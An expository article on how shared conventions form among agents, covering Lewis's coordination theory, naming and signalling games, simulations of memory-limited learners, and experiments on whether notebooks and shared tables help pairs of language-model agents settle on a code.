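# Persistent memory and the forming of shared conventions among AI agents

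## Conventions and what an AI agent can remember

A convention is a regularity of behaviour that each member of a group follows because they expect the others to follow it, even though a different one would have worked as well. Examples include driving on the right and the meanings of most words. People settle many conventions without explicitly agreeing to them. An LLM agent is a large language model that a program calls repeatedly to act, for instance to write code or bargain with another agent. When agents work together and no designer has told them which name, code or division of labour to use, they have to settle on one themselves. The model does not learn between calls, so a convention lasts only through text passed to the agents in later calls, such as a log of recent events or a private notebook. The kind of text affects whether a convention forms and how long it lasts.

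### Coordination problems

The standard analysis comes from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969). In a coordination problem, which game theorists call a coordination game, two or more agents must each choose, and their interests largely coincide. At least two combinations of choices are stable in the strong sense that each agent would do worse by changing course alone, and nobody would gain if one other agent changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to dine together and do not care where. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

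| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The choices need not be identical, so long as they fit together. When a phone call drops, for example, one party has to call back while the other waits.

Lewis first defined a convention as a regularity in a recurring coordination problem where everyone conforms, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform provided the others do. A later version in the same book adds that all this must be common knowledge (everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on) and that a different regularity could also have solved the problem. One example comes from Lewis's home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents came to follow the rule that the original caller rang back, though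 a rule that the other party rang back would have worked nearly as well.

Some definitions of convention require less knowledge and expectation than Lewis's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the philosopher Ruth Millikan counts any pattern that people reproduce mainly because of precedent, whether or not they reason about it. In computer science, *On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997) defines a convention as a rule that restricts every agent to one particular strategy. These looser definitions are easier to apply to language models, since it is unclear whether a model expects anything in Lewis's sense. Experimenters can at least check whether a model's choices change when they change the record of what other agents did.

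### Why reasoning does not settle the choice

A should go to Luigi's if B is more likely than not to go there, and B is in the same position. So A tries to work out what B will do, but that depends on what B thinks A will do, and so on, which leaves A with no starting point. Any argument for Luigi's is also an equally good argument for Fabio's if the names are swapped. The most ambitious attempt to derive a unique answer from rationality, by the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, has each diner choose at random, as the Stanford Encyclopedia notes. Two people who do so with even odds miss each other half the time. Coordination is harder still when the stakes are unequal. In one of Lewis's tables, a player gains 3 if both choose the first option but loses 26 by choosing it when the other chooses the second, so a player needs to be more than 90 per cent confident of a match before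 the first option is worth trying.

Something outside the payoffs has to break the tie. One candidate is salience, where an option stands out and each player expects the others to notice it. Language models can use salience to coordinate. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models matching problems that human volunteers had answered earlier. The models often matched one another as well as the people had, or better, but did badly where the obvious answer depended on culture. Extra reasoning did not help. In one model's logs, long rationales ended in an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option on the list, but the experimenters had shuffled the list.

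Copies of a single model also have an advantage when they must match and a handicap when they must differ. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), copies of the same model played one round with no messages and no history. Many did well at matching. When the best outcome required different choices, several of the smaller open models scored close to the worst possible result because both copies tended to pick the same thing. Since copies can match without any memory, a high matching rate is weak evidence of a convention unless the experimenter has first ruled out a shared preference.

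The other candidate is precedent. If A and B met at Luigi's last week, both have a reason to go back. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, analysed repeated games in which players use precedents to reach and maintain coordination. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, objected that a rational player cannot work out what to do next from precedent alone. After one meeting at Luigi's, "go to Luigi's again" and "alternate between the two restaurants" both fit what happened, and either would work if both players followed it. Goyal and Janssen concluded that players need a prior convention about how to interpret the past. The objection seems logically right, but in practice most people share the habit of repeating what worked, and at least some language models have it too.

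### The signalling game and the naming game

In a signalling game a sender knows something that a receiver does not, and the signals have no fixed meaning. Lewis's example is the church sexton who signals to Paul Revere with lanterns: none if the British soldiers are staying home, one if they are coming by land, two if by sea. Any of the six one-to-one codes would have worked equally well.

Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Structure*, built a version for two LLM agents. There are eight objects: every combination of red or blue, circle or square, and small or large. In each round, both agents see the same four candidates, but only the sender is told which one is the target. The sender then transmits a short string of letters. Suppose each string has two letters from A to E. There are then 25 possible messages, called the channel capacity, and about 44 billion ways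 to assign a different message to each object. In the first round, the target is the small blue square and the sender transmits CE. The receiver has to guess, with a one in four chance of being right, and picks the large blue circle. Both agents then learn the true target. The next time the small blue square is the target, the sender can repeat CE and the receiver can interpret it, if both still have a record of the failed round.

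In the naming game, members of a group meet in random pairs, each agent picks a name, and both score if the names match. In the version in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), each agent earns 100 points for a match and loses 50 for a mismatch. Suppose the available names are the letters Q and M. If one agent picks Q and its partner picks M, both lose 50 points, and the prompt for each agent's next round includes both choices and the result.

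That small record changes behaviour a great deal. With an empty memory, the model Llama 3.1 70B chose Q 49 per cent of the time and M 51 per cent. After one success it repeated the winning name 99.4 per cent of the time, and after one failure it switched 97.3 per cent of the time. Goyal and Janssen said players would already have to share the habit of repeating a success. Switching after a failure is less useful. If the same two agents met again immediately, with only their mismatch on record, both would probably switch, and on Ashery and colleagues' figures they would match about one time in twenty. Drawing partners at random from a group makes such repeated mismatches unlikely, but the example shows that a memory helps only if the agents' responses to it are compatible.

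*A gentle introduction to the minimal Naming Game* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes a version of the game played by a speaker and a hearer, both simulated agents much simpler than a language model. Each agent keeps a list of words for one object. The speaker says a word from its list, or a new word if the list is empty. If the hearer's list lacks the word, the round fails and the hearer adds it. If the list contains the word, the round succeeds and both agents delete all their other words. This deletion is part of how the group reaches agreement, and it is one of several ways forgetting can help.

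### What carries over from one call to the next

Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. In the experiments here, the weights stay the same throughout the task, so a call to the model changes nothing inside it. An agent therefore remembers from earlier calls only what a surrounding program puts in its next prompt. In Talebirad and colleagues' set-up, the agent returns a structured record containing its message and, in some conditions, the text of a notebook. The program copies the notebook text into that agent's next prompt.

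The simplest kind of memory is a rolling window, which shows the agent its last few interactions and drops the oldest as new ones arrive. An agent with no other memory is a window-only agent, which some papers call stateless. Persistent memory is any stored record that stays available after the interactions it records have left the window. The main kinds of store differ in whether they outlast the window, who can read them, and how they change.

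| Store | Outlasts the window? | Who can read it? | How does it change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling window | No | One agent | Each new round displaces the oldest |
| Private notebook | Yes | One agent | The agent rewrites the whole text |
| Private slot list | Yes | One agent | The agent adds or edits one entry at a time |
| Shared table | Yes | All the agents | The program compiles it from successful rounds |
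| Running log | Yes | One agent or several | The agent or program adds lines and removes none |

Talebirad and colleagues tested all of these except the running log. They limited the notebook to 150 words and the slot list to ten entries.

How an agent updates its memory determines how that memory can fail. An agent that rewrites its whole notebook every round can drop or alter a correct entry each time. If it edits one entry at a time, the others stay unchanged, including any that have become false. If it only adds to a running log, nothing is lost, but the log keeps both old and new versions of a rule and eventually grows so long that only selected lines can go into the prompt.

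It also matters who can read the memory. Lewis's agents need to expect the same thing of one another, but if each has a private memory, the two records can come to differ without either agent noticing until rounds begin to fail. A shared store, meaning any persistent memory that more than one agent can read, removes this risk. It comes close to common knowledge only if the agents know that the others read it too, and some systems don't give them this information.

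### What a 20-round window leaves out

Talebirad and colleagues gave every agent a window of 20 rounds. With eight equally likely objects, each appears as the target 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 times in the window on average. But the chance that a given object is missing from all 20 rounds is (7/8)^20, or about 7 per cent, and the chance that it appears exactly once is about 20 per cent. At least one of the eight objects is missing from the window 47 per cent of the time.

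In a game of 200 rounds, the sender should get a target that does not appear in the window about a dozen times after the first 20 rounds. If there are exactly eight messages and the window shows the other seven objects, each with a different message, the sender can find the right message by elimination. With 25 messages, 18 are left, so elimination does not help. The sender may well choose a new message for an object that already had one, and the receiver has no record of either.

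A naming game with a single object does not have this problem. Each time the agents follow the convention, a new example of it enters the window, so even a short window can preserve it. In the eight-object game, each round refreshes the convention for only one of the eight objects.

A short note can fill the gap. In one run with 25 messages, the sender's notebook contained the line "A=red, B=small, C=blue, D=circle, E=square" and a reminder to use colour and shape first and size only if needed. If the small red square has not come up for 20 rounds, the window holds no message for it, but the note still gives A followed by E. The sender therefore keeps the rule after losing the rounds that established it. Lewis thought human precedent works in much the same way, as when a driver knows that Americans drive on the right but can't cite a single occasion.

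The note covers only the sender's half of the arrangement, and it leaves out how often the rule has worked and whether the receiver still follows it. Agents can coordinate without identical notebooks. In that run the receiver kept a list of whole messages and their meanings instead, and the pair still reached 88 per cent accuracy.

### Success, agreement and stability

A round succeeds when the names match or the receiver finds the target. Successes are easy to count, but they can happen without any convention. On average, two players who each choose between Q and M by coin toss match half the time, and they match five times in a row once in every 32 attempts.

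Agreement means that all the agents use the same convention. Baronchelli measures it separately from success, by counting the different words still in use, and a group has agreed when only one is left. A group can be down to two words and still have a low success rate. If 24 agents are split into two settled camps of 12, each with its own word, random pairs will match 48 per cent of the time. Every agent has a firm habit, but the group matches about as often as it would if each agent chose between the two words at random.

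In the signalling game, agents can score well with a code that doesn't distinguish every object. Suppose the sender always names colour and shape but never size. The small and large red squares then share a message, which is a collision, and so does every other pair that differs only in size. A receiver who understands this code has to guess only when the object that shares the target's message is among the other three candidates. This happens three times in seven, and the guess is right half the time, so the agents would succeed in 79 per cent of rounds even though no object has its own message. For this reason, Talebirad and colleagues report collisions as well as accuracy.

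A convention is stable if it stays the same over time. Goyal and Janssen's definition of coordination requires that, from some round onwards, the players keep to one of the matching combinations with a probability close to 1. Two players who switched between Q and M in step would succeed every time but fail that test. With LLM agents, the more common worry is convention drift, in which agents gradually change the meanings of signals they had already agreed on. An average over a whole run can hide drift, since 80 per cent accuracy could describe a steady pair or one that climbed to 95 per cent and then fell to 65. Talebirad and colleagues report accuracy in blocks of 50 rounds, which makes a late decline visible, and they read the senders' notebooks to check whether the letters' meanings had changed.

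## Theory and simulations of simple learners

Economists and computer scientists were studying agents with limited memories long before anyone connected two language models. Their agents follow a fixed rule, such as copying what most of their recent partners did, so a researcher can vary how much the agents remember and hold everything else constant. In several of these models, agents agree more often if they ignore or discard part of the past, though the effect depends heavily on which part.

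### Adaptive play

Young (1993), in *The Evolution of Conventions*, showed that a population can learn to coordinate with only a little rationality and without the common knowledge in Lewis's later definition. Young called the process adaptive play, and Bokrantz (2010) describes it in *Nash equilibrium selection by convention*. In each round, one player for each role is drawn at random from a large population. Each player samples *k* of the *m* most recent rounds at random, assumes that the other side will behave as it did in those *k*, and makes the best reply. The new round then joins the record and the oldest drops out. The whole population in effect shares this record, though each player sees only part of it.

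The population has a convention once it has played one stable combination of choices for *m* rounds in a row. Every possible sample then looks the same, so no agent has a reason to choose differently. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing a book by Young, describes this as everyone having made the same move for as long as anyone can remember.

If the players read the whole record, so that *k* equals *m*, they may never settle on a convention. Suppose the two diners from the previous section each remember three evenings. A has been to Luigi's three times, B has been to Fabio's three times, and each now goes to the restaurant the other has visited most often.

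| Evening | A's last three | B's last three | A goes to | B goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | L, L, L | F, F, F | Fabio's | Luigi's |
| 5 | L, L, F | F, F, L | Fabio's | Luigi's |
| 6 | L, F, F | F, L, L | Luigi's | Fabio's |
| 7 | F, F, L | L, L, F | Luigi's | Fabio's |

The two histories are mirror images, so following the majority always sends the diners to different restaurants. By evening 9 they are back where they were on evening 5, and they keep missing each other forever. Bokrantz gives a similar example with unequal payoffs.

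Now suppose each diner recalls only one of the last three evenings, picked at random. On evening 5, A will probably recall Fabio's and B Luigi's, but either may recall the less common visit instead, so they meet with probability 4/9. There is a 13 per cent chance that they meet at the same restaurant on evenings 5, 6 and 7, after which they remember only that restaurant and the convention is permanent. If they don't, they get more chances later. In general, if a population with any record reaches a convention within *M* rounds with probability at least *p* > 0, the chance that it still has none after *r* × *M* rounds is at most (1 − *p*)^*r*, which shrinks towards zero as *r* grows.

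Wang and Sandholm, in *Reinforcement Learning to Play an Optimal Nash Equilibrium in Team Markov Games*, prove that a close variant of adaptive play converges if *m* ≥ *k*(*L* + 2), where *m* is the length of the record and *k* is the size of the sample. If players switch to a best reply one at a time, *L* is the fewest switches that can reach a stable combination of choices from the worst starting point. One switch is always enough for the diners, so they meet the condition if they sample at most a third of the record. Much of the later literature uses a limit of one half, but Holdahl and van den Nouweland (2024), in *Minimally incomplete sampling and convergence of adaptive play in 2×2 games*, showed that leaving out any part of the record is enough when two players have two options each.

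Incomplete sampling works because it gives the two players different evidence, so they do not always switch at the same moment. Inertia can have the same effect. In a related model from *Social Coordination and Social Change* (Young 1996), players see the full distribution of the previous round's choices, but each sticks to its old choice with some fixed probability. If two mismatched diners each stay put half the time, exactly one of them moves half the time, and they meet. The Llama model in Ashery and colleagues' naming game had very little of this inertia.

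Convergence results for these models also usually assume that agents have equal memories, meaning that they all draw samples of the same size. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) finds that a population with both small-sample and large-sample agents can often remain stably uncoordinated.

Young also let players make occasional mistakes, so no convention is permanent. Suppose two hunters get 4 each for hunting stag together and 2 each for hunting hare together. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. Stag is the better choice only if more than two-thirds of the sampled partners hunted stag. With a sample of ten, four mistakes are enough to overturn a stag convention, but a hare convention takes seven. If mistakes are rare, the population therefore spends almost all its time hunting hare, and each hunter gets half as much as they would if both hunted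 stag.

This result depends on how players sample past rounds from memory. In a variant by the economist Sjaak Hurkens, which Bokrantz compares with Young's, a player may draw the same round more than once. A single mistake can then fill much of a sample and overturn either convention, so both remain possible in the long run.

### Keeping the choice and forgetting the evidence

Young's players consult a record of the whole population, whereas Shoham and Tennenholtz gave each agent only its own history, which is closer to a private notebook. They simulated 100 agents, each starting with one of two options at random. In each iteration, two randomly chosen agents met, and each gained a point if their options matched and lost a point otherwise.

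The agents followed a rule called highest cumulative reward, under which an agent switches if the other option has earned it more in total over the period it remembers. In this game, that means the agent adopts whichever option it has seen its partners use more often, and keeps its current option if there is a tie.

Each trial lasted 800 iterations, so an agent had about 16 meetings on average. When agents kept their full memory, more than 85 per cent of them ended up with the same option in 3,010 of 4,000 trials (75 per cent). When agents erased their history every time they changed option, this happened in 3,298 trials (82 per cent). With that many trials, chance is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

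Erasure left the current option in place. An agent that had just moved from Q to M kept M and lost only the evidence that had led it there. That evidence was slight. Each meeting shifts the balance between the options by one, and the agent switches as soon as the balance tips, so M leads by exactly one meeting at that moment, whether the agent has had three meetings or thirty. With its history intact, the agent would go back to Q after two successive meetings with Q users, but after erasure it would go back after one. Erasure therefore makes wavering agents slightly more responsive and does not affect agents whose option has been working.

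When Shoham and Tennenholtz erased every agent's history at fixed intervals, conventions emerged less often as the erasures became more frequent. This is probably because erasure also affects agents with good evidence. An agent whose option leads by eight meetings loses the whole lead, and will then switch after meeting a single agent that uses the other option.

The exception was agents that reconsidered their choice only once every 100 iterations or more. They did better when they started each period with an empty history than when they relied on the full one. By then, much of the old information described choices their partners had since changed.

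A rolling window, which eventually drops early meetings, also beat full memory. Early meetings are a poor guide because they happened when the population was still evenly split. But a very short window gives the agent too few meetings to judge by. The best size was between two and three times the number of agents, or 200 to 300 iterations for a population of 100. Only two agents meet in each iteration, so a window of that size holds just four to six of an agent's own meetings.

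With a window of 3*n* iterations, all *n* agents agreed in fewer than 3*n* log *n* iterations. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that no rule based on agents' own histories can produce agreement faster than some multiple of *n* log *n*. An agent that starts with the wrong option cannot change until it is randomly picked for a meeting, and it takes about that long for every agent to be picked.

### Codes that get stuck halfway

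Agents forming a code for several things may settle for one that is only partly right. This can't happen when two agents choose a single name, because they either match or don't. Barrett and Zollman (2008), in *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language*, studied partly right codes in signalling games with equal numbers of states, signals and acts, where each state has one correct act.

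The basic agents learn by drawing balls from urns. Suppose there are three states. The sender has an urn for each state, containing one ball for each signal, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, containing one ball for each act. In state 2, the sender draws signal 1 from its urn for that state and sends it. The receiver draws act 2 from its urn for signal 1, which is correct. Each agent puts its ball back and adds another of the same kind, so the sender's chance of using signal 1 in state 2 rises from a third to a half. After a failure, they put the balls back and add nothing. They never permanently remove a ball, so they remember every success.

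With two equally likely states, this process always leads to a perfect code, but with more states it often does not. Barrett and Zollman ran each version 1,000 times, for a million rounds each, and counted a run as a failure if the agents were succeeding less than 80 per cent of the time at the end.

| States, signals and acts | Share of runs that failed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.096 |
| 4 | 0.219 |
| 8 | 0.594 |

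The failed runs still did better than chance. The agents had reached what game theorists call a partial pooling equilibrium, where some states share a signal and other signals go to waste. Here is one with three states:

| State | Signal sent | Receiver's act | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 or 2, with equal odds | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 or 2, with equal odds | 1/2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with equal odds | 3 | 1 |

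Signal 1 is ambiguous, while signals 2 and 3 are synonyms. If the states are equally likely, the agents succeed (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) ÷ 3 = 2/3 of the time. They could reach a perfect code by using signal 2 for state 2, but they would have to change together. If the sender changes alone, the receiver still responds to signal 2 with act 3, so state 2 always fails and the average drops to (1/2 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = 1/2. If the receiver alone starts treating signal 2 as state 2, state 3 fails half the time and the average is again 1/2. By this point the urns hold thousands of balls from past successes, so the one ball added by an occasional lucky accident barely changes the odds.

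The simplest solution is a rule that Barrett and Zollman call win-stay/lose-randomize. An agent remembers only its current choice for each state or signal. After a success, it keeps the choice it made. After a failure, it picks again at random for that state or signal and leaves its other choices unchanged.

Suppose the receiver answers signal 1 with act 1, the sender uses signal 3 for state 3, and signal 2 is unused, though the receiver would answer it with act 3. State 2 comes up, the sender uses signal 1, and the round fails. Both pick again, and by chance the sender chooses signal 2 for state 2 while the receiver keeps act 1 for signal 1. The next time state 2 comes up, the sender uses signal 2, the receiver answers with act 3, and the round fails again. This time the sender happens to pick signal 2 again and the receiver switches to act 2. Every state now has its own signal, and the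 code stops changing because no round fails any more. Barrett and Zollman prove that such a path exists from every starting code, for any number of states, so the agents eventually reach a perfect code with probability 1. The argument has the same form as the one for adaptive play.

Agents need some randomness in how they respond to failure. If agents in the two-state game always switch after a failure, they cycle through the same states and reach a perfect code only if they start with one. Llama seems to have followed a similar rule in the naming game, where it nearly always repeated a choice that succeeded and switched after a failure.

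Win-stay/lose-randomize cannot cope with errors. If the receiver mishears one signal in a perfect code, both agents pick again, and their new choices may cause further failures. Learners with longer memories are less sensitive to a single error.

A more gradual kind of forgetting avoids this problem. Barrett and Zollman also studied a model that psychologists developed to describe human learning, in which the weight of past experience fades by a fixed fraction with every update. They tested it on a harder three-state game in which one state comes up 80 per cent of the time and the other two 10 per cent each.

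| Fraction forgotten per update | Average success rate | Runs below 93 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.944 | 36.4% |
| 0.01 | 0.986 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.964 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.937 | 0% |

At the slowest rate of forgetting, an experience loses half its weight after about 700 updates, and more than a third of the runs got stuck. At the next rate, this takes about 70 updates, and no runs got stuck. At faster rates, the agents forgot so quickly that they kept making mistakes in a code they had already worked out.

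Forgetting alone is not enough, however. In a third model, agents average each new payoff with the old ones, and a separate setting controls how strongly they favour the option with the better record. When that preference was weak, no run came close to a perfect code at any rate of forgetting, because the agents never stopped experimenting. When it was stronger, changing the rate of forgetting from very slow to very fast raised the share of near-perfect runs from 51 to 99.9 per cent.

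Methods other than forgetting also work. In the eight-state game, agents that removed a ball after each failure and added two after each success did much better than the basic urn learners. Barrett and Zollman add that random disturbances to the agents' memories help as well. A method seems to help if it keeps agents trying alternatives while their code is poor and lets them stop once it is good.

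### Memory and the shape of the network

Villatoro, Sen and Sabater-Mir (2009), in *Topology and memory effect on convention emergence*, found that groups of 100 agents took longer to agree as memory size increased. This does not show that short memories help, because the simulation used the agents' memories to calculate rewards. Each agent kept a list of its own recent actions, and when two agents met, the program combined their lists to find the majority action. An agent that chose the majority action earned a share of the reward in proportion to how often it had chosen that action before, and an agent that chose the other action earned nothing.

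Suppose one agent's last five actions were four As and a B, and its partner's were three As and two Bs. A is the majority action, with seven appearances, so choosing A earns the first agent 4/7 and the second 3/7. Villatoro and colleagues attribute the slowdown to this reward function, because each action counts for less in a longer list and agents therefore learn less from each meeting. The function is a plausible model of reputation, where people reward a record of conformity, but the result is weak evidence about what happens when agents simply have more of the past to read.

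Their findings on networks are more useful. In some networks, a few well-connected hubs link to one another, and each hub also has its own followers, who meet nobody else. When both agents learned from every meeting, different hubs and their followers could settle on different conventions, and the split lasted. For a hub to change, it has to lose a series of ties against another hub and happen to try the other action before its own followers pull it back. The number of meetings this takes grows with the size of the memory, so here a long memory does protect a local convention against the wider group.

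Villatoro and colleagues then gave better-connected agents larger rewards. This helped in networks where hubs had different numbers of connections, but the split remained when the hubs had the same number and both agents learned from each meeting.

### When agents misjudge their agreement

The agents discussed so far do not judge whether they agree. In practice they may need to, since an agent that thinks a code is settled can stop checking it. Liu, Tsang and Kelly (2026), in *Forgetting Our Way to Shared Meaning*, simulated pairs of agents that had to agree on the boundary between categories.

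Each agent stores a typical example, or prototype, of every category and labels an object by the nearest one. Suppose the objects are numbers from 0 to 1. Agent 1 uses label A up to 0.8, B up to 0.9 and C above that, while agent 2 uses A up to 0.1, B up to 0.6 and C above that. They give the same label to only a fifth of the range. When both see the number 0.5, agent 1 announces A and agent 2 announces B. Agent 1 then moves its prototype of B a little towards 0.5, and agent 2 does the same with its prototype of A. If the labels match, neither agent changes its prototypes.

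The simulations used objects with seven dimensions and three, five or ten categories. Adaptive agents moved a prototype by a fixed 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the distance. Non-adaptive agents started with the same percentage but reduced it every round, so early experience counted for more and more. Both kinds of pair saw the same objects in the same order.

Liu and colleagues measured agreement in two ways. Actual convergence meant that the two agents' prototypes were close together, which only the experimenters could see. Perceived convergence meant a long enough run of matching labels, such as 30 in a row when there were three categories.

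The adaptive pairs brought their prototypes close together sooner and ended up closer, but the non-adaptive pairs perceived convergence sooner. Liu and colleagues conclude that adaptive agents tend to underestimate how well they agree, while non-adaptive agents tend to overestimate it. They suggest that adaptive agents keep moving their prototypes, which occasionally causes a mismatch and breaks a run of matches even though the categories are close. In this account, non-adaptive agents settle into fixed habits, which can produce long runs of matches even when their categories differ.

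Chance can also produce such a run. Two agents that label 95 per cent of objects alike have about a 21 per cent chance of matching on any given 30 objects in a row, and they will probably do so at some point in a long conversation.

The result needs some caution. The size of the gap means little because the headline comparisons pool many settings and count pairs that never converged as having taken the maximum number of rounds. Each pair also had two agents of the same kind. "Forgetting" here means giving new experience a constant weight, which gradually dilutes old experience but never erases it.

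### What the models predict for notebooks

Shoham and Tennenholtz's results favour a notebook that records the current convention, in a line such as "A=red", and leaves out most of the history behind it. An agent that kept a running log instead, and gave every line equal weight, would be slow to notice that its partner had changed.

Barrett and Zollman's results suggest that the same notebook should make a code last longer whether or not the code is good. A code that names colour and shape but never size usually succeeds, so a pair that has written it down may see little reason to change it. A pair with only a rolling window is more likely to lose the code and so to find a better or worse one. A notebook may also make errors last longer, because an agent that writes down a misunderstanding reads it again every round, much as a player in Hurkens's variant can draw the same mistake repeatedly.

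There is good reason to doubt that all these results carry over to language models. Shoham and Tennenholtz deliberately barred their agents from using the names of the options or the identities of their partners. A language model receives the names as input and may be biased toward one before the first round.

Urn learners also treat every state separately, so what they learn about the small red square doesn't help them with the large one. A language model that works out that A means red can apply this to all four red objects at once, so it should learn far faster than an urn learner. The failure rates for urn learners come from runs of a million rounds, whereas Talebirad and colleagues' agents played 200. But generalizing this way could also make a failure more damaging, since a model that misreads one bad round may rewrite the whole code, where an urn learner would change nothing.

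Simulated learners also differ from AI agents in how they record the past. In the simulations, the program counts past events correctly and discards them at a rate the researcher has chosen. An AI agent's notebook contains whatever the model wrote, which may be wrong, and the model may treat it as a fixed instruction in one round and ignore it in the next. None of the learning rules above includes such errors or inconsistent use.

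Shoham and Tennenholtz hoped to borrow results from physics, population genetics and economics, where many simple units also influence one another. They found that small differences in the set-up changed the dynamics so much that borrowing was very difficult or impossible. Their own results may not carry over to a language model with a notebook, which differs from their agents at least as much as those agents differ from the systems studied in the other fields.

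## Two agents inventing a code, with and without a notebook

The signalling game that Talebirad and colleagues published in July 2026 is the most direct test of whether notebooks help two language models agree on a code. Pairs with notebooks usually did better than pairs with only a rolling window. In one comparison, though, the notebook made no difference, and pairs using a more structured kind of note did worse than pairs without notes.

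Two copies of gpt-5.4-mini played each 200-round game, one always as the sender and the other always as the receiver. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4 mini and nano*, this is a small, fast model for high-volume work. After each round both agents learned the true target, so even a failed round gave the receiver a correct example of what the sender had meant. Every agent could see a rolling window of recent rounds, which covered 20 rounds unless the experimenters were testing its length. Some agents had no other memory, while others also had a private notebook, a private slot list, a slot list with a summary note, or a table that both agents could read. Each condition ran with one or more seeds, which are numbers that fix the random choices in a game, such as the order of the targets.

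### What the scores measure

The main measure is accuracy over the last 50 rounds, when a pair has had time to settle on a code. Guessing among the four candidates gives 0.25. Fifty rounds is a small sample, so a pair with a long-run success rate of 0.75 could easily score from 0.63 to 0.87. Many conditions had only one run, so a gap of 0.05 or 0.10 between two of them is weak evidence of a real difference.

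The collision rate is the share of the eight objects whose most frequent message is also the most frequent message for some other object. Accuracy can be high even when the collision rate is high, because the receiver chooses among four objects, not eight. For example, if a code never gives size, the objects collide in four pairs, but a receiver who reads the code perfectly still scores 1 − (3/7)(1/2), or about 0.79. The same reasoning gives the best possible score for other faulty codes.

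| How the eight objects share messages | Different messages | Collision rate | Score of a perfect reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 8 | 0 | 1.00 |
| One pair shares | 7 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Two pairs share | 6 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Three pairs share | 5 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Four pairs share | 4 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Two groups of four share | 2 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

These limits assume that a message means the same thing regardless of the other candidates. The sender also sees the candidates, so the agents could instead agree to rank them by colour, then shape, then size, and send the target's rank. Four messages would then be enough for a perfect score.

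A second experiment shows how much the candidates can help the receiver. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026) paired two different models, GLM-5 as sender and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as receiver. Their first game used 4,096 objects, each a string of four letters, and the receiver chose among eight. If the sender encodes each letter separately, a repeated letter produces a repeated block in the message. A receiver that knows nothing else about the code can still rule out candidates with the wrong pattern of repeats, which raises accuracy from chance (0.125) to 0.589. Anand and colleagues therefore treat only scores above 0.589 as possible evidence of a shared code. Talebirad and colleagues' game has no comparable baseline, and the table above is a partial substitute.

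Talebirad and colleagues also report topographic similarity, which measures whether similar objects get similar messages. Anand and colleagues calculate it by counting, for every pair of objects, the features that differ and the single-letter edits needed to turn one message into the other, then taking the rank correlation between the two counts. If the first letter gives the colour and the second the shape, a red circle might be AC, a red square AD and a blue square BD. Changing one feature changes one letter, so the score is high. If the messages are arbitrary strings, the score is near zero.

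High topographic similarity does not mean that a code works. The colour-and-shape code leaves out size, so it has four collisions. In one of Talebirad and colleagues' runs, a pair with notebooks reached 0.88 with no collisions, despite a topographic similarity of −0.04. The measure can also miss structure. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Shared Languages*, point out that synonyms, homonyms and free word order all lower a language's score, even if it builds its words from meaningful parts. Most of Talebirad and colleagues' pairs used plain lists of strings and meanings, and only an occasional sender combined letters by rule.

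### Five kinds of memory

The first comparison covered all five designs, with three runs each. Messages had three letters from a three-letter alphabet, which gives 27 possibilities.

| Memory besides the 20-round window | Late accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shared table | 0.827 |
| None | 0.660 |
| Private notebook | 0.653 |
| Slot list | 0.527 |
| Slot list with a summary note | 0.460 |

The gap between the notebook and no notebook is one round in 150.

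This set of messages may be part of the reason, because it is awkward to use. In a later run with 27 messages, a pair with notebooks scored 0.58 although the sender's usual messages did not collide. A perfect reader would have identified every target from those messages, so either the sender often departed from them or the receiver misread them. The window-only pair in the matching run scored 0.66 although half of its objects collided. Its topographic similarity was 0.53, the highest of any window-only run in that series. Its code was faulty but fairly regular, and a receiver can work out a regular code from the examples in its window, whereas it has to learn a list of arbitrary strings entry by entry.

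Three-letter strings from a small alphabet are also easy to confuse. Two random strings have the same letter in at least one position 70 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for two-letter strings from a five-letter alphabet, which give almost the same number of possible messages.

The poor result for slot lists is harder to explain. Suppose the sender moves the message ABA from one object to another and edits only the second object's entry. The list now gives ABA two meanings. An agent that rewrites its whole notebook has a chance to notice the conflict. A summary note adds another record that can disagree with the list. Both explanations are guesses, since the experiment did not test them.

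Separate entries can work well elsewhere. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that operate everyday software such as email and file systems. One agent rewrote its entire memory at every step, and one rewrite cut the text from 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words) to 122. Accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent it achieved with no such memory. The paper's alternative outperformed full rewriting. It adds and updates separate entries, tracks how often each one has helped or done harm, and removes duplicates. A rewrite can lose far less from a 150-word notebook about eight objects, so the two results do not conflict.

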